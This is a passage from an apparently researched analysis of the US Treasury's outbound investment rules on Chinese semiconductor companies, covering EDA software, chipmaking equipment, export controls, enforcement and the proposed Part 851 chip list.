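Part 850 does not define EDA software. BIS's description for 3D006 covers tools for designing, analysing, optimising and validating a chip or circuit board, but the Treasury did not adopt it. An investor has to work from the words "for the design of integrated circuits or advanced packaging" and from the definitions of "develop" and "produce".

**Companies that use the software.** A company does not develop EDA software merely by using it, but chip designers also write their own, from short scripts that automate a commercial program to complete tools for tasks that no commercial program does well. One commenter asked the Treasury to exempt companies that modify, configure or test another firm's technology for their own use. Instead, the Treasury limited the definition of "develop" to "substantive" modifications. Routine maintenance and repair are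 not substantive, but changes that improve a product's capabilities or adapt them to a new purpose are, apparently even if the company never sells the result.

A literal reading could turn many investments in ordinary chip designers from notifiable into prohibited. For example, engineers at a company designing 28-nanometre microcontrollers might write a program that places memory blocks better than their commercial tool does. The company would then have developed software for the design of chips, and Part 850 sets no minimum amount of such software. Nearly every serious chip designer writes some code like this. If all of it counted, the Treasury's large class of notifiable chip designers would be almost empty, which the Treasury can hardly have intended. Scripts that only configure a commercial program are therefore probably safe. A separate design tool is riskier, especially if the company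 has a team working on it or offers it to others.

The same reasoning helps foundries. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files that describe its transistors and layout rules. Some of these files contain code that EDA programs run. The kit is better viewed as data for design software, since otherwise nearly every Chinese foundry would count as an EDA developer.

**Reusable circuit designs.** Many companies sell blocks of circuitry, called IP cores, that customers build into their own chips. A core may be a processor or a memory controller, and the seller often delivers it as Verilog text. In testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Isaacs (2025) groups EDA and core IP together as one research-intensive segment of the supply chain. But a company that only develops cores falls outside the software ban, because a core is part of a circuit rather than a tool for making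 circuits. It is unclear whether developing a core counts as designing an integrated circuit. If it does, the limits for chips apply.

In the draft rule, the Treasury Department explained that licences and sales of goods needed no explicit exemption because the rule does not cover them. An American company can therefore license a core or a design program to a Chinese customer without breaking Part 850, although it may need an export licence. When the Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether helping a customer integrate a product might count as doing the customer's work, the Treasury answered that a supplier falls under the rule only if it performs a listed activity itself.

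Engineers use general simulation software to model heat, vibration and electromagnetic fields when designing products as different as aircraft and chips. Such a program is probably not "for" chip design under Part 850 just because chip designers use it. If its developer adds a module that calculates how heat spreads through a stack of dies, that module probably is "for" chip design. The developer can't avoid this by pointing to its other customers, because the Treasury removed the word "exclusively".

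It is less clear whether the entry for EDA software covers two specialised kinds of program. One simulates the physics of a single transistor and the steps of making it, and manufacturers use it to develop new processes. The other, computational lithography, distorts the shapes on a mask so that they print correctly on the wafer. The industry often counts both as EDA, but they serve manufacturing more than circuit design. An investor might reasonably argue that the entry doesn't cover them, though a cautious one would ask the Treasury first.

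Since 2020, Synopsys has sold AI software that searches for better chip layouts. A Chinese equivalent counts as electronic design automation (EDA) software under the outbound investment rule, regardless of how much computing power its training used. A general chatbot that can write code in many languages, including the hardware language Verilog, is not made for designing chips, so only the rule's separate limits for AI systems would apply to it.

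A general model that a company has trained further on chip designs falls between these two. If the company sells the result as a design assistant, it has made a substantive modification and has probably developed EDA software. The final rule added a note, reproduced in WilmerHale's comparison, that exempts companies that fine-tune another firm's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use, but the note applies only to the AI entries. A chip designer that adapts an open model to its own circuits, for use only by its own engineers, may therefore be exempt as an AI developer and still face the ban as an EDA developer.

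**Chinese subsidiaries of American suppliers.** Synopsys and Cadence employ software developers in China. A subsidiary organised there is itself a covered foreign person if it develops EDA software, so an American parent needs an exception to invest in it. Part 850 provides one for listed work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association had worried that companies could not tell when improved products became a "new" activity. The EDA entry helps them because it does not distinguish between generations, so a subsidiary that moves from 28-nanometre tools to 5-nanometre ones is still doing the same listed activity.

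### Machines for factories and packaging lines

Part 850 bans investment in companies that develop or produce three groups of manufacturing products. The first is front-end equipment, the machines that turn a blank wafer into a finished one, before the chips are cut apart. As with software, the outline covered only machines designed "exclusively" for making chips in volume. The draft removed that word, and the Treasury kept the new wording in the final rule.

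The entry has no node limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the Treasury to exclude older equipment because its technology is readily available, easy to copy and already common in Chinese factories. It suggested following the Commerce Control List, in which BIS describes machines by their capabilities, such as how precisely a lithography machine aligns one layer with the next.

Experience in China has weakened the case for a limit based on older equipment. A factory can make finer features than its lithography machine can print in one exposure by splitting a dense pattern across several exposures, a method called multi-patterning. SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone of 2023 without the lithography machines that other foundries had adopted for their newest chips. The node a factory can reach depends on how it combines its machines as well as on what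 each can do. Toolmakers also improve their machines. AMEC, the etching company that Walden's founder advised, began with machines for 65 nanometres and later supplied TSMC's 5-nanometre lines.

This argument is weaker for some machines. A company that makes simple cleaning equipment for old factories may never produce anything more sensitive, and American investors could fund it with little risk. The association's point about copying also supports both sides. If Chinese companies can copy a machine easily, American help adds little, but an American investor loses little by staying away. The Semiconductor Industry Association cites a report that SMIC and CXMT were trying to do without foreign supplies, which suggests that Chinese toolmakers have willing customers and will probably find investors at home.

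The entry covers fabrication from a blank wafer onward, so it does not include furnaces that grow the silicon crystal that wafers are cut from. The word "volume" seems to exclude laboratory machines that handle a few wafers for research, but the Treasury Department set no numerical threshold. Suppliers of parts are probably excluded too, because the entry refers to equipment and the Treasury confirmed that selling a product to a covered foreign person does not make the seller one. For example, a Chinese company that makes vacuum pumps for Naura would not come under the ban unless the pumps themselves count as fabrication equipment.

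The second group, equipment for volume advanced packaging, first appeared in the 2024 draft. It includes machines that bond dies directly to one another or etch the holes for through-silicon vias. It excludes machines that attach ordinary wires, so Americans don't have to report investments in their makers. It is less clear whether the group includes saws that cut wafers into dies, because packaging companies need them for both simple and advanced products. The rule requires front-end machines to be "designed for" volume fabrication, but the packaging entry lacks the word "designed", so a saw's maker has less reason to assume that a general-purpose saw is excluded.

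An investor can break these bans before any equipment is made. In explaining the draft, the Treasury Department gave the example of an American who buys a factory in China intending to convert it to make equipment for advanced packaging. The ban covers the purchase even if the conversion later fails.

The third group covers any commodity, material, software or technology "designed exclusively" for use in or with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print with light of a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for older advanced machines. ASML is the only company that sells them, and it has never delivered one to China. A complete EUV machine would already count as front-end equipment, so this group mainly adds items used in or with one, such as mirrors, light sources and light-sensitive chemicals.

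Here the Treasury kept "exclusively", with good reason, since EUV machines contain many ordinary parts and without the word the ban might cover a supplier of screws. Because of the word, though, an American could probably fund a Chinese start-up developing a powerful laser that suits an EUV light source but also cuts metal. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Parts suppliers like the laser start-up may be important to such a project.

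### The export rules of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, a month before Part 850 took effect, BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The software included design programs for chips made by multi-patterning and programs for computational lithography. Neither depends on gate-all-around transistors, so BIS was restricting software for older technology than it had in August 2022. This supports the Treasury's decision not to tie its ban to the 2022 limit. But BIS still restricted only software with particular functions, and did not restrict most software for older chips.

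The same day, BIS put 140 organisations on the Entity List, including Empyrean, Naura and more than a hundred others connected with chipmaking tools. The listings made little difference to American investors, because Part 850 would soon ban private investment in EDA developers and toolmakers whether or not BIS had listed them. The listings also left in place the exception for publicly traded shares, so an American could still buy shares in Empyrean on the Shenzhen stock exchange.

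### The halt on software sales in 2025

For about six weeks in 2025, the export controls on design software were as broad as the investment ban. On 23 May BIS began telling the large suppliers that they needed a licence to send EDA software to China. The requirement covered ECCN 3D991, a category that includes ordinary design software, which most Chinese customers can normally buy without a licence. Synopsys told its staff to stop sales and services in China and withdrew its financial forecasts. Shares in Empyrean and Primarius rose sharply.

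The United States was then in a trade dispute with China, which had restricted exports of the rare earth metals that many industries need for magnets. After the two governments agreed to ease some of their restrictions, BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, and the three suppliers began restoring access.

American officials probably did not consider every sale of design software an acute threat, since they were willing to resume sales as part of a trade deal. They could still defend the investment ban. A Chinese customer of Synopsys depends on updates, support and new licences, which Washington can cut off, as it had just shown. An investor who helps a Chinese developer build a competing product reduces that dependence, and nobody can take the help back. This is a better argument for the flat ban than any the Treasury has published, but it holds only while Chinese designers keep buying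 American software.

The six-week halt gave Chinese chip designers a reason to stop relying on American tools. Reinsch and Junusova (2025) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American export rules push China to develop its own design software and services, and so weaken the technological lead they are meant to protect. The halt was too short to show whether Chinese designers could manage without American tools, since many could keep using software they had already installed. In September the American supplier Synopsys reported disappointing sales of IP cores and partly blamed the restrictions, which had disrupted new chip projects in China. If customers now want a Chinese supplier in case American sales stop again, Chinese developers will gain sales and domestic investors, and the loss of American capital will matter less to them.

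### The Cadence case

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in penalties and plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Between 2015 and 2021 it had supplied design hardware, software and IP cores to China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers that BIS believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The university placed its orders under an alias, the Central South CAD Center, and some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was. Cadence also transferred some of the technology to Phytium, a chip designer with close links to the university.

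The case is strong evidence that design software, including older software, matters to China's military. Phytium's processors from those years were mostly 28- and 16-nanometre products, so a control on gate-all-around software would not have covered the tools for designing them. The case is weaker evidence for restricting investment, because the university got what it needed by buying about $45 million worth of products, and Part 850 would not have prevented any of those sales.

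## The rule in operation, January 2025 to autumn 2026

Part 850 had been in force for about 21 months when the Treasury Department proposed to replace it. In that time, the department received about 100 notifications of investments in chip and AI companies. Those who filed included venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. The department also answered more than 50 frequently asked questions and looked for deals that investors had failed to report or that might have been illegal.

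### Notifications and guidance

A hundred notifications in 21 months is about 57 a year, but the number of deals was probably lower. Every American investor in a notifiable deal must file separately, so a funding round with four American funds produces four notifications. A convertible loan can produce two, one when the investor makes the loan and another when it converts into shares. The total also combines chips and AI, so it is unclear how many notifications concerned chip companies.

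The count is an even weaker measure of compliance, because nobody knows how many deals investors should have reported. A low count might mean that few Americans still invest in these companies, or that some don't report their investments. The count can't measure the effect of the ban, since an investor who drops a prohibited deal has nothing to file.

Finding unreported deals takes staff, and the Treasury has asked for few. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) in *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*.

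U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives investors little help with the chip definitions. The May 2025 edition has 44 answers, mostly about who must comply and which kinds of deal are covered. One explains how to add up the computing power used to train an AI system, but none explains how to calculate a chip's TPP, whether the ban covers a 22-nanometre FDSOI factory, or what counts as EDA software. The only chip company in the examples makes gallium chips, and it appears in an answer about buying land for a factory. Perhaps investors' lawyers found BIS's notes on TPP clear enough, or perhaps investors had already given up on companies near the limits.

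One answer did settle whether buying shares in a non-Chinese parent company counts as an indirect investment in its Chinese chip subsidiary, a question that had troubled Davis Polk. If the parent does not meet the 50 per cent test, the purchase counts only if the investor knows, or has reason to know, that the money is meant for the subsidiary. A prospectus in which the parent mentions funding the subsidiary is enough to meet this condition.

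### How an investor learns what a private company's chip can do

A private company has no duty to publish its chips' performance, so the investor has to ask for this information. When the U.S. Treasury judges whether an inquiry was "reasonable and diligent", it considers the questions the investor asked, the contractual assurances it obtained or tried to obtain, and its efforts to find non-public information. It also considers whether the investor searched public sources and commercial databases, whether the company's answers were consistent with those sources, and whether the investor deliberately avoided learning something.

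Suppose a private company in Shanghai advertises an AI chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,000 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 8,000, above the limit of 4,800. The company replies that the advertised figure is based on the chip skipping zeros. If so, the dense figure is 500 trillion and the TPP is 4,000. The investor then needs the die area, because at that TPP the chip reaches the density limit of 5.92 unless it has more than about 676 square millimetres of non-planar silicon. The investor should also ask about speeds at other bit lengths, because the highest TPP counts. The company's next chip matters too, because designing a covered chip is enough for a ban.

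An investor considering a factory asks about the node, the shape of the transistors, and the half-pitch or number of layers in its memory chips. The investor can check some of the answers independently, because a laboratory can open a chip already on sale and examine its transistors, but a laboratory can't do this for a process still in development.

The investor may ask the company to confirm its answers in the contract, for example by promising that no chip it sells or is designing reaches the limits of 3A090.a. The Treasury accepts such a promise as evidence that the investor had no reason to know otherwise, provided that the investor had no other relevant information and saw no warning signs, but it does not treat the promise as a safe harbour. Warning signs include evasive answers and a refusal to provide information or sign the promise. If the company in Shanghai would not disclose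 its die area, the investor could hardly rely on a general assurance that the chip was legal.

A start-up that needs money has a motive to describe its chip as slower than it is. If a proper inquiry gave the investor no reason to know of banned work, the investment was lawful, even if the company was doing such work at the time. An investor who actually learns of the banned work later must report the deal within 30 days, but need not keep checking. An investor who was aware, when investing, of a high probability that the company would move into listed work counts as having known.

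An investor who files a notification can expect only an acknowledgement of receipt. The Treasury may ask questions, but it does not confirm that the investor classified the deal correctly. An investor who mistakes a prohibited deal for a notifiable one could therefore report it in good faith, receive no objection, and still own an illegal investment.

### Publicly traded shares

None of this work is necessary for most purchases on a stock exchange. An American may buy publicly traded shares in a Chinese chip designer without telling the Treasury, even if its chips exceed the limits or it is on the Entity List, as long as the buyer gets no more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder. (The separate ban on shares in the Chinese military-industrial companies on the Treasury's list still applies.)

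The fund industry considers this exception essential. ICI (2025), the trade association of American investment funds, urged the Treasury to keep it, along with the exception for buying shares in mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. An index fund buys the companies in its index, and its managers don't advise those companies or sit on their boards.

The exception was less clear for new shares, which investors often agree to buy before trading starts. The Treasury clarified this on 23 December 2025. The table applies its answers to a Chinese company that designs chips above the limits of 3A090.a, using the descriptions in Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) and Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026).

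| What the American does | Result |
|---|---|
| Buys shares in a private funding round | Prohibited |
| Agrees before the listing to buy shares, and acquires them once they are trading | Allowed |
| Underwrites the listing and acquires shares before they are trading | Prohibited |
| Buys newly issued shares identical to those already trading | Allowed |
| Buys a note that converts only into publicly traded shares | Allowed |
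| Buys traded shares and gets the right to appoint a director | Prohibited |

The Treasury also reversed its position on the right to nominate directors for a shareholder vote. Chinese law can give this right to anyone with as little as 1 per cent of a company's shares. In 2024 the Treasury did not consider it a standard minority protection, so an American fund could have lost the exception by buying enough shares to gain the right. The Treasury now accepts the right if shareholders in a similar position generally have it.

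Lawyers disagree about underwriters, the banks that organise a share offering and sometimes own the shares briefly. Egan and colleagues read the Treasury's new answers as allowing a bank to hold shares temporarily during a first listing. Debevoise and Simpson Thacher think a bank that takes shares before they trade may still break the rule. Their reading is better, because the relevant answer exempts only services "that do not include the acquisition of an equity interest", and an earlier example treats an underwriter's own purchase as a covered transaction.

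### Chinese AI chip designers on the stock market

Several of China's leading AI chip designers went public while lawyers were working through these questions. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren followed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Enflame completes China’s four-dragons IPOs* (Peddie, 2026) names Enflame as the last of the group. Enflame planned to raise $893 million in Shanghai, according to *China GPU race, Part 2* (Li, 2026).

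Biren's fundraising shows how much depends on the listing date. In June 2025 it raised about 1.5 billion yuan ($207 million) privately, mainly from state-linked investors, according to Reuters' *China AI chip firm Biren raises new funds, plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Americans could not legally have taken part. BIS had put Biren on the Entity List in October 2023, as Tom's Hardware reported, and Biren's chips alone would probably have led to a ban. By Biren's figures, its BR100 processor, presented in 2022, performs 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 16,384.

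Six months later, Biren sought to raise up to HK$4.9 billion ($630 million) in a public share offering, about three times what it had raised privately. Once the shares were trading, any American could buy them without filing a form.

When investors buy existing shares on an exchange, they pay other shareholders, but the money from a new issue goes to the company. Biren planned to spend 85 per cent of the proceeds on research and development, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Seeks Up to USD630 Million*. The Treasury has allowed Americans to subscribe to new shares, so they can directly fund the design work that the ban is meant to stop them from funding.

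The Treasury can defend this with its theory of intangible benefits. One small shareholder among thousands brings money, which China has plenty of, but no advice or introductions. The defence is weaker for cornerstone investors, large institutions that commit in advance to buying part of an offering. Hong Kong prospectuses name them, which reassures other buyers. The Treasury worried about this kind of prestige when it wrote the rule, yet Simpson Thacher expects cornerstone investors to be among those the new guidance helps.

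Hong Kong shares are also easier for Americans to buy than Shanghai shares, which foreigners generally reach through special channels. *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that MetaX wanted to list in Hong Kong by the end of the year. Moore Threads, which is also on the Entity List, had similar plans. Its shares had risen 420 per cent since their Shanghai debut, according to *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%* (Dina, 2026). The Treasury's count of notifications will not show how many Americans buy such shares, because nobody has to report an exempt purchase.

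### The first penalty

In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for failing to report an investment of about $92,500, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The Treasury announced the penalty, the first under the programme, on 7 October. The company was Amidi, LLC, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled bought a stake in Noematrix, a private company in Shanghai that develops AI and robots. In a statement reproduced in *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), the Treasury said it found the deal through its own market monitoring.

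The fine was more than twice the investment and somewhat over half the legal maximum. When the Treasury issued Part 850, that maximum was the greater of $368,136 and twice the value of the deal. Amidi could have made the investment lawfully by filing a form. The Treasury evidently wants investors to comply with the reporting duty even for small deals, and to keep track of what their foreign funds buy.

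The investment was presumably notifiable because Part 850 covers Chinese companies that develop AI intended for controlling robots. The case did not test any of the chip definitions, including those based on TPP or transistor type. The penalty came 15 months after the investment, so other deals from 2025 may still lead to fines.

### Selling chips to China and funding their designers

Since January 2026, the United States has been more willing to sell China AI chips than to let Americans fund their Chinese competitors. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. Pillsbury (2026) describe the BIS rule that followed on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has

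- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total bandwidth to its DRAM memory below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS set both limits just above the figures for the MI325X, the faster of the two chips that Trump had named. The second limit covers memory bandwidth, which neither TPP nor performance density measures.

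To qualify, the exporter must have an independent American laboratory test samples in the United States. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States, and may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers, and the chips may not go to military users. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first.

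BIS changed how it reviews export licence applications but did not change the limits in 3A090.a. Part 850 refers to those limits, so the investment ban still begins at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 if the chip's performance density is high enough. An American company may therefore get a licence to sell China a chip with more than three times the TPP at which the ban stops an American fund from investing in a private Chinese chip designer.

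There are good reasons to treat chip sales and investment differently. A Chinese company that buys American chips, like one that uses American design software, still depends on supplies that the US government can cut off, but nobody can take back the help an investor has given. A company that buys H200s also has less need to buy from Biren or Moore Threads, leaving those companies less revenue to spend on their next chips. And BIS can attach conditions to each sale and refuse a suspicious buyer, while the Treasury doesn't review any investments in advance.

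However, the US government justifies the ban by what China's armed forces and security services could do with the chips, and it makes little difference to them whether a processor comes from the United States or China. If the government is willing to let Chinese companies buy H200s, it is hard to see why a start-up designing a chip with a third of the H200's performance poses a "particularly acute" threat. The argument about dependence also holds only if Chinese customers keep choosing American chips, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had made building its own national champions in this field a priority.

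The difference therefore makes more sense as a way to hold back Nvidia's Chinese rivals than as a way to keep a certain level of computing power out of China. But a policy against rivals would depend on which Chinese companies were likely to become competitive, so it would not need a threshold based on an American chip from 2020.

Some members of Congress want to reduce the mismatch by tightening export controls instead. Pillsbury describes a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would require the government to send Congress a certification 30 days before approving a licence to export such chips to China. John Molenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, warned the Commerce Department that a worldwide shortage of DRAM could make the new policy's requirements hard to meet.

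### Separating the rule's effect from the earlier decline

There is little public evidence on American investment in Chinese chip companies since 2025. The notifications leave out exempt purchases and abandoned deals, and press reports on funding rounds often name only some of the investors. The steep fall in American venture capital that Rhodium Group measured came before Biden issued his order, so the rule did not start the decline.

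The rule may still have pushed investment lower or kept it from recovering. Some investors probably withdrew in advance, since Biden announced the controls almost seventeen months before they took effect. A simple comparison of 2024 with 2025 would miss that response. The Treasury also has no earlier filings to compare with the new ones, because the reporting duty and the ban began on the same day.

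To estimate the rule's effect, a researcher could compare American funds with other foreign funds that had backed the same kinds of Chinese chip company. If the American funds stopped investing and the others did not, the rule would be a likely cause, although pressure from Congress and fear of further sanctions would also have affected the Americans more than others. Comparing American investment in Chinese chip companies with American investment in Chinese biotechnology, which the rule did not cover, would be less informative because investors were already moving from chips to biotechnology by 2022. A wider gap after 2025 might only continue that trend.

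The leading Chinese chip designers have had no obvious shortage of money. Biren found state-linked investors in 2025 and then turned to the stock market, as its competitors did. Moore Threads' revenue rose 147 per cent to 1.74 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Dina. These companies might have grown even faster with American advice, but companies that are ready to list need a venture capitalist's help least. The ban is more likely to affect small start-ups that have no product yet, and their funding is rarely reported.

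## The 2025 statute and the October 2026 proposal

Congress made the outbound programme permanent on 18 December 2025, when it enacted the COINS Act as part of the annual defence act. Part 850 had been in effect for just under a year, too short a time for anyone to measure the programme's effects. The Act leaves nearly all the technical definitions to the Treasury, which proposed a new set on 22 October 2026.

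### What the COINS Act fixes

Until then the programme rested on Biden's executive order, which any later president could have revoked, and on a national emergency that lapses unless the president renews it each year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the programme to last longer now that it has a statute and its own funding. Covington (2025), another law firm, reads the Act as "locking in the core" of the existing rule while leaving the government flexibility in carrying it out. A later administration could loosen the definitions but could not end the programme without Congress.

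According to Pillsbury's comparison of the Act with Part 850, the Act's prohibited class for chips is "advanced semiconductor technology and microelectronics", and its notifiable class is the same phrase without "advanced". The Treasury must define "advanced" and has until 13 March 2027, 450 days after enactment, to issue final regulations. By Pillsbury's account, Congress drew this distinction only for chips. In the other sectors it named (AI systems, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems), the Treasury has more freedom to ban all investment.

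The Treasury Secretary may also add technologies to the five sectors after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment. Secretary Scott Bessent has used this power to propose adding biotechnology, according to the Treasury press release reproduced in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). High-performance computing is only partly new to the programme, though Pillsbury counts it as new, because Part 850 already bans investment in builders of large supercomputers as part of its chip list.

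The law firm Latham & Watkins lists several changes that would help investors. The Act exempts certain underwriting in which a bank holds shares temporarily, which should settle the lawyers' dispute over first listings in the banks' favour. Unlike Part 850, it also provides for feedback from the Treasury, either confidential and non-binding or published without names. An investor who can't tell whether a 22-nanometre FDSOI factory counts as advanced could ask before signing. The Act also exempts very small deals, and the Associated Press reported that the Treasury's proposal would apply only above $50,000. Amidi's stake of about $92,500 would have been over that limit.

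The programme will no longer apply only to China. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), lists the proposed countries of concern as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Wilson Sonsini's list of the countries in the Act also includes the Maduro regime in Venezuela. None of the added countries has a chip industry comparable to China's, and American sanctions have long blocked most investment in them. That could change for Russia, because President Trump waived sanctions on it after a diesel deal, days before the Treasury published its proposal.

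Covington points to another new power, which allows but doesn't require the president to sanction foreign companies that are on certain government lists or have significant operations in China's defence or surveillance sectors. Full sanctions would be far more serious for a chip company than losing American investors, because they can also cut it off from dollar payments.

### The proposed chip list

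Bessent wants the rule to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). For chips, the proposed Part 851 would ban investment in several more technologies and require reports on some that the programme has never covered. The table compares the current rule with the changes that Rhodium Group reports.

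| Technology | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Banned for companies that fabricate DRAM at 18 nm or less or use advanced packaging; otherwise notifiable | Banned |
| Radiation-hardened chips | Notifiable, unless banned on other grounds | Banned |
| Inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography | Not covered | Banned |
| Compound semiconductors | Fabricating chips from gallium compounds banned; other chip work notifiable | Developing silicon carbide, gallium nitride and III-V semiconductors banned |
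| Photonic chips | Notifiable, unless banned on other grounds | Banned |
| Optical components and co-packaged optics | No separate entry | Banned |
| Interconnects for high-performance computing | No separate entry | Notifiable |
| Any other chip | Designing, fabricating or packaging notifiable | Developing or producing notifiable, including testing and assembly |
| Mature-node manufacturing equipment | Front-end machines for volume fabrication banned at every node | Notifiable |
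| Back-end and test equipment | Machines for volume advanced packaging banned; the rest not covered | Notifiable |
| AI chips at or above the 3A090.a limits | Designing banned | No change reported |
| EDA software | Developing or producing banned | No change reported |

The Treasury Department has probably kept the definitions in the last two rows. It says it adopted definitions and concepts from Part 850 where they are consistent with the Act, and Rhodium Group's summary of the chip changes mentions neither definition. If the 3A090.a limits carry over, so does their mismatch with the January 2026 export policy, which allows BIS to license sales to China of chips far above those limits.

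The flat ban on investing in EDA developers is harder to justify under the Act. A program that only lays out washing-machine controllers is not advanced in any ordinary sense of the word, unlike a chip that reaches the 3A090.a limits. The Treasury could reply that Congress told it to set the technical parameters. It could add that Congress knew about the flat ban when it wrote the Act, and would have said so if it had wanted to narrow the ban. That is a reasonable argument, but an investor who challenged the ban in court could rely on the word "advanced" in the Act, which was not possible under the executive order.

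The new wording may also matter. Rhodium Group describes the class of other chips in terms of "development or production", while Part 850 uses "designs", "fabricates" and "packages". If the Treasury keeps Part 850's wide definition of development and applies it to chips, investors will no longer have to guess when an idea for a chip becomes a design. It will still be unclear whether a block of circuitry that other companies build into their chips is itself a chip.

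### High-bandwidth memory and radiation-hardened chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside an AI processor, gets its speed from the width of its connection. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, each carrying 6.4 billion bits a second, so it delivers 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or about 819 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) called HBM "important for advanced computing" when it introduced export controls on the memory that December.

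BIS measures HBM by its bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth divided by the area of the stack. The control, ECCN 3A090.c, begins at 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes a licence exception for memory with a density under 3.3, which applies only if the exporter and the buyer meet several other conditions. An HBM3 stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres and has a density of nearly 7.

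The case for an HBM entry is that the limits for AI chips don't cover memory. A Chinese processor with a modest TPP can run a trained language model well if it has fast memory, as Nvidia's H20 does. The entry would mainly add companies that design HBM but leave the fabrication and stacking to others. The existing ban already applies to CXMT, which makes DRAM below the 18-nanometre limit, and to any company that joins memory dies with through-silicon vias.

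The entry for radiation-hardened chips would make more difference. Radiation in space or from a nuclear explosion can flip the bits in a chip's memory, cause short circuits, and gradually shift the voltage at which its transistors switch. Engineers protect chips by changing the manufacturing process, such as by building the transistors on an insulating layer, or by adding duplicate circuits that override a faulty one. Military satellites and nuclear missiles need these chips, many of which are old by commercial standards. The RAD750, the main processor of NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, dates from 2001 and uses manufacturing generations of 150 nanometres and above.

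Under Part 850, an American who invests in a Chinese company making an equivalent of the RAD750 normally only has to report it, because the chip is far too old and slow to fall under any of the technical bans. Process node is the wrong measure of military value for such chips, so a separate entry makes sense. That entry will need a numerical threshold, because every chip tolerates some radiation. BIS's export controls use several, including a total absorbed dose of 5,000 grays, which is hundreds of times what most satellites in low orbit receive in a year.

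### Lithography inputs and compound semiconductors

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines print with light of 248 or 193 nanometres. They make most of the world's chips, from older ones to the 7-nanometre processors that SMIC produces by multi-patterning. Part 850 bans investment in companies that make complete DUV machines, but its entry for lithography inputs covers only items designed exclusively for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An American may therefore fund a Chinese supplier of 193-nanometre lasers or of the light-sensitive chemicals used with them.

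That gap is hard to justify. China has no EUV machines in production, so its most advanced factories use DUV, and a better Chinese laser or lens would help them sooner than any EUV part. But factories making 130-nanometre chips also use the same lasers and chemicals. If the final rule bans investment in all DUV inputs, an American could invest in a Chinese company that builds machines for older chips, and would have to report it, but could not invest in the company that supplies the lasers for those machines. The Treasury could avoid this by limiting the entry to inputs for finer features, or by repeating the word "exclusively" in some form.

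Compound semiconductors consist of two or more elements, unlike silicon. Silicon carbide and gallium nitride have a wide band gap, meaning it takes about three times as much energy to free an electron in them as in silicon. Chips made from them can handle higher voltages and temperatures than silicon chips. III-V semiconductors, a family that includes gallium nitride, combine an element such as gallium or indium with one such as nitrogen, arsenic or phosphorus. Some emit light efficiently, and the lasers in fibre-optic links are often made of indium phosphide.

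The proposal widens the existing entry by adding materials and by covering development as well as fabrication. A Chinese company that designs gallium radar amplifiers for another company to make is notifiable today and would come under the ban. The ban would also cover developers of silicon carbide chips, whose biggest customers are makers of electric cars. Tesla has used silicon carbide to control its motors since the Model 3. Silicon carbide also has military uses, and is the usual base on which manufacturers grow gallium nitride for radar. The Treasury was asked in 2024 to separate civilian from military chips and refused. That refusal would affect more companies under the wider entry, because American investors would have to stay out of private companies in a large part of China's electric-car supply chain. The ban would not apply to European investors such as STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian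 company that agreed in 2023 to build a silicon carbide factory in Chongqing with the Chinese company Sanan.

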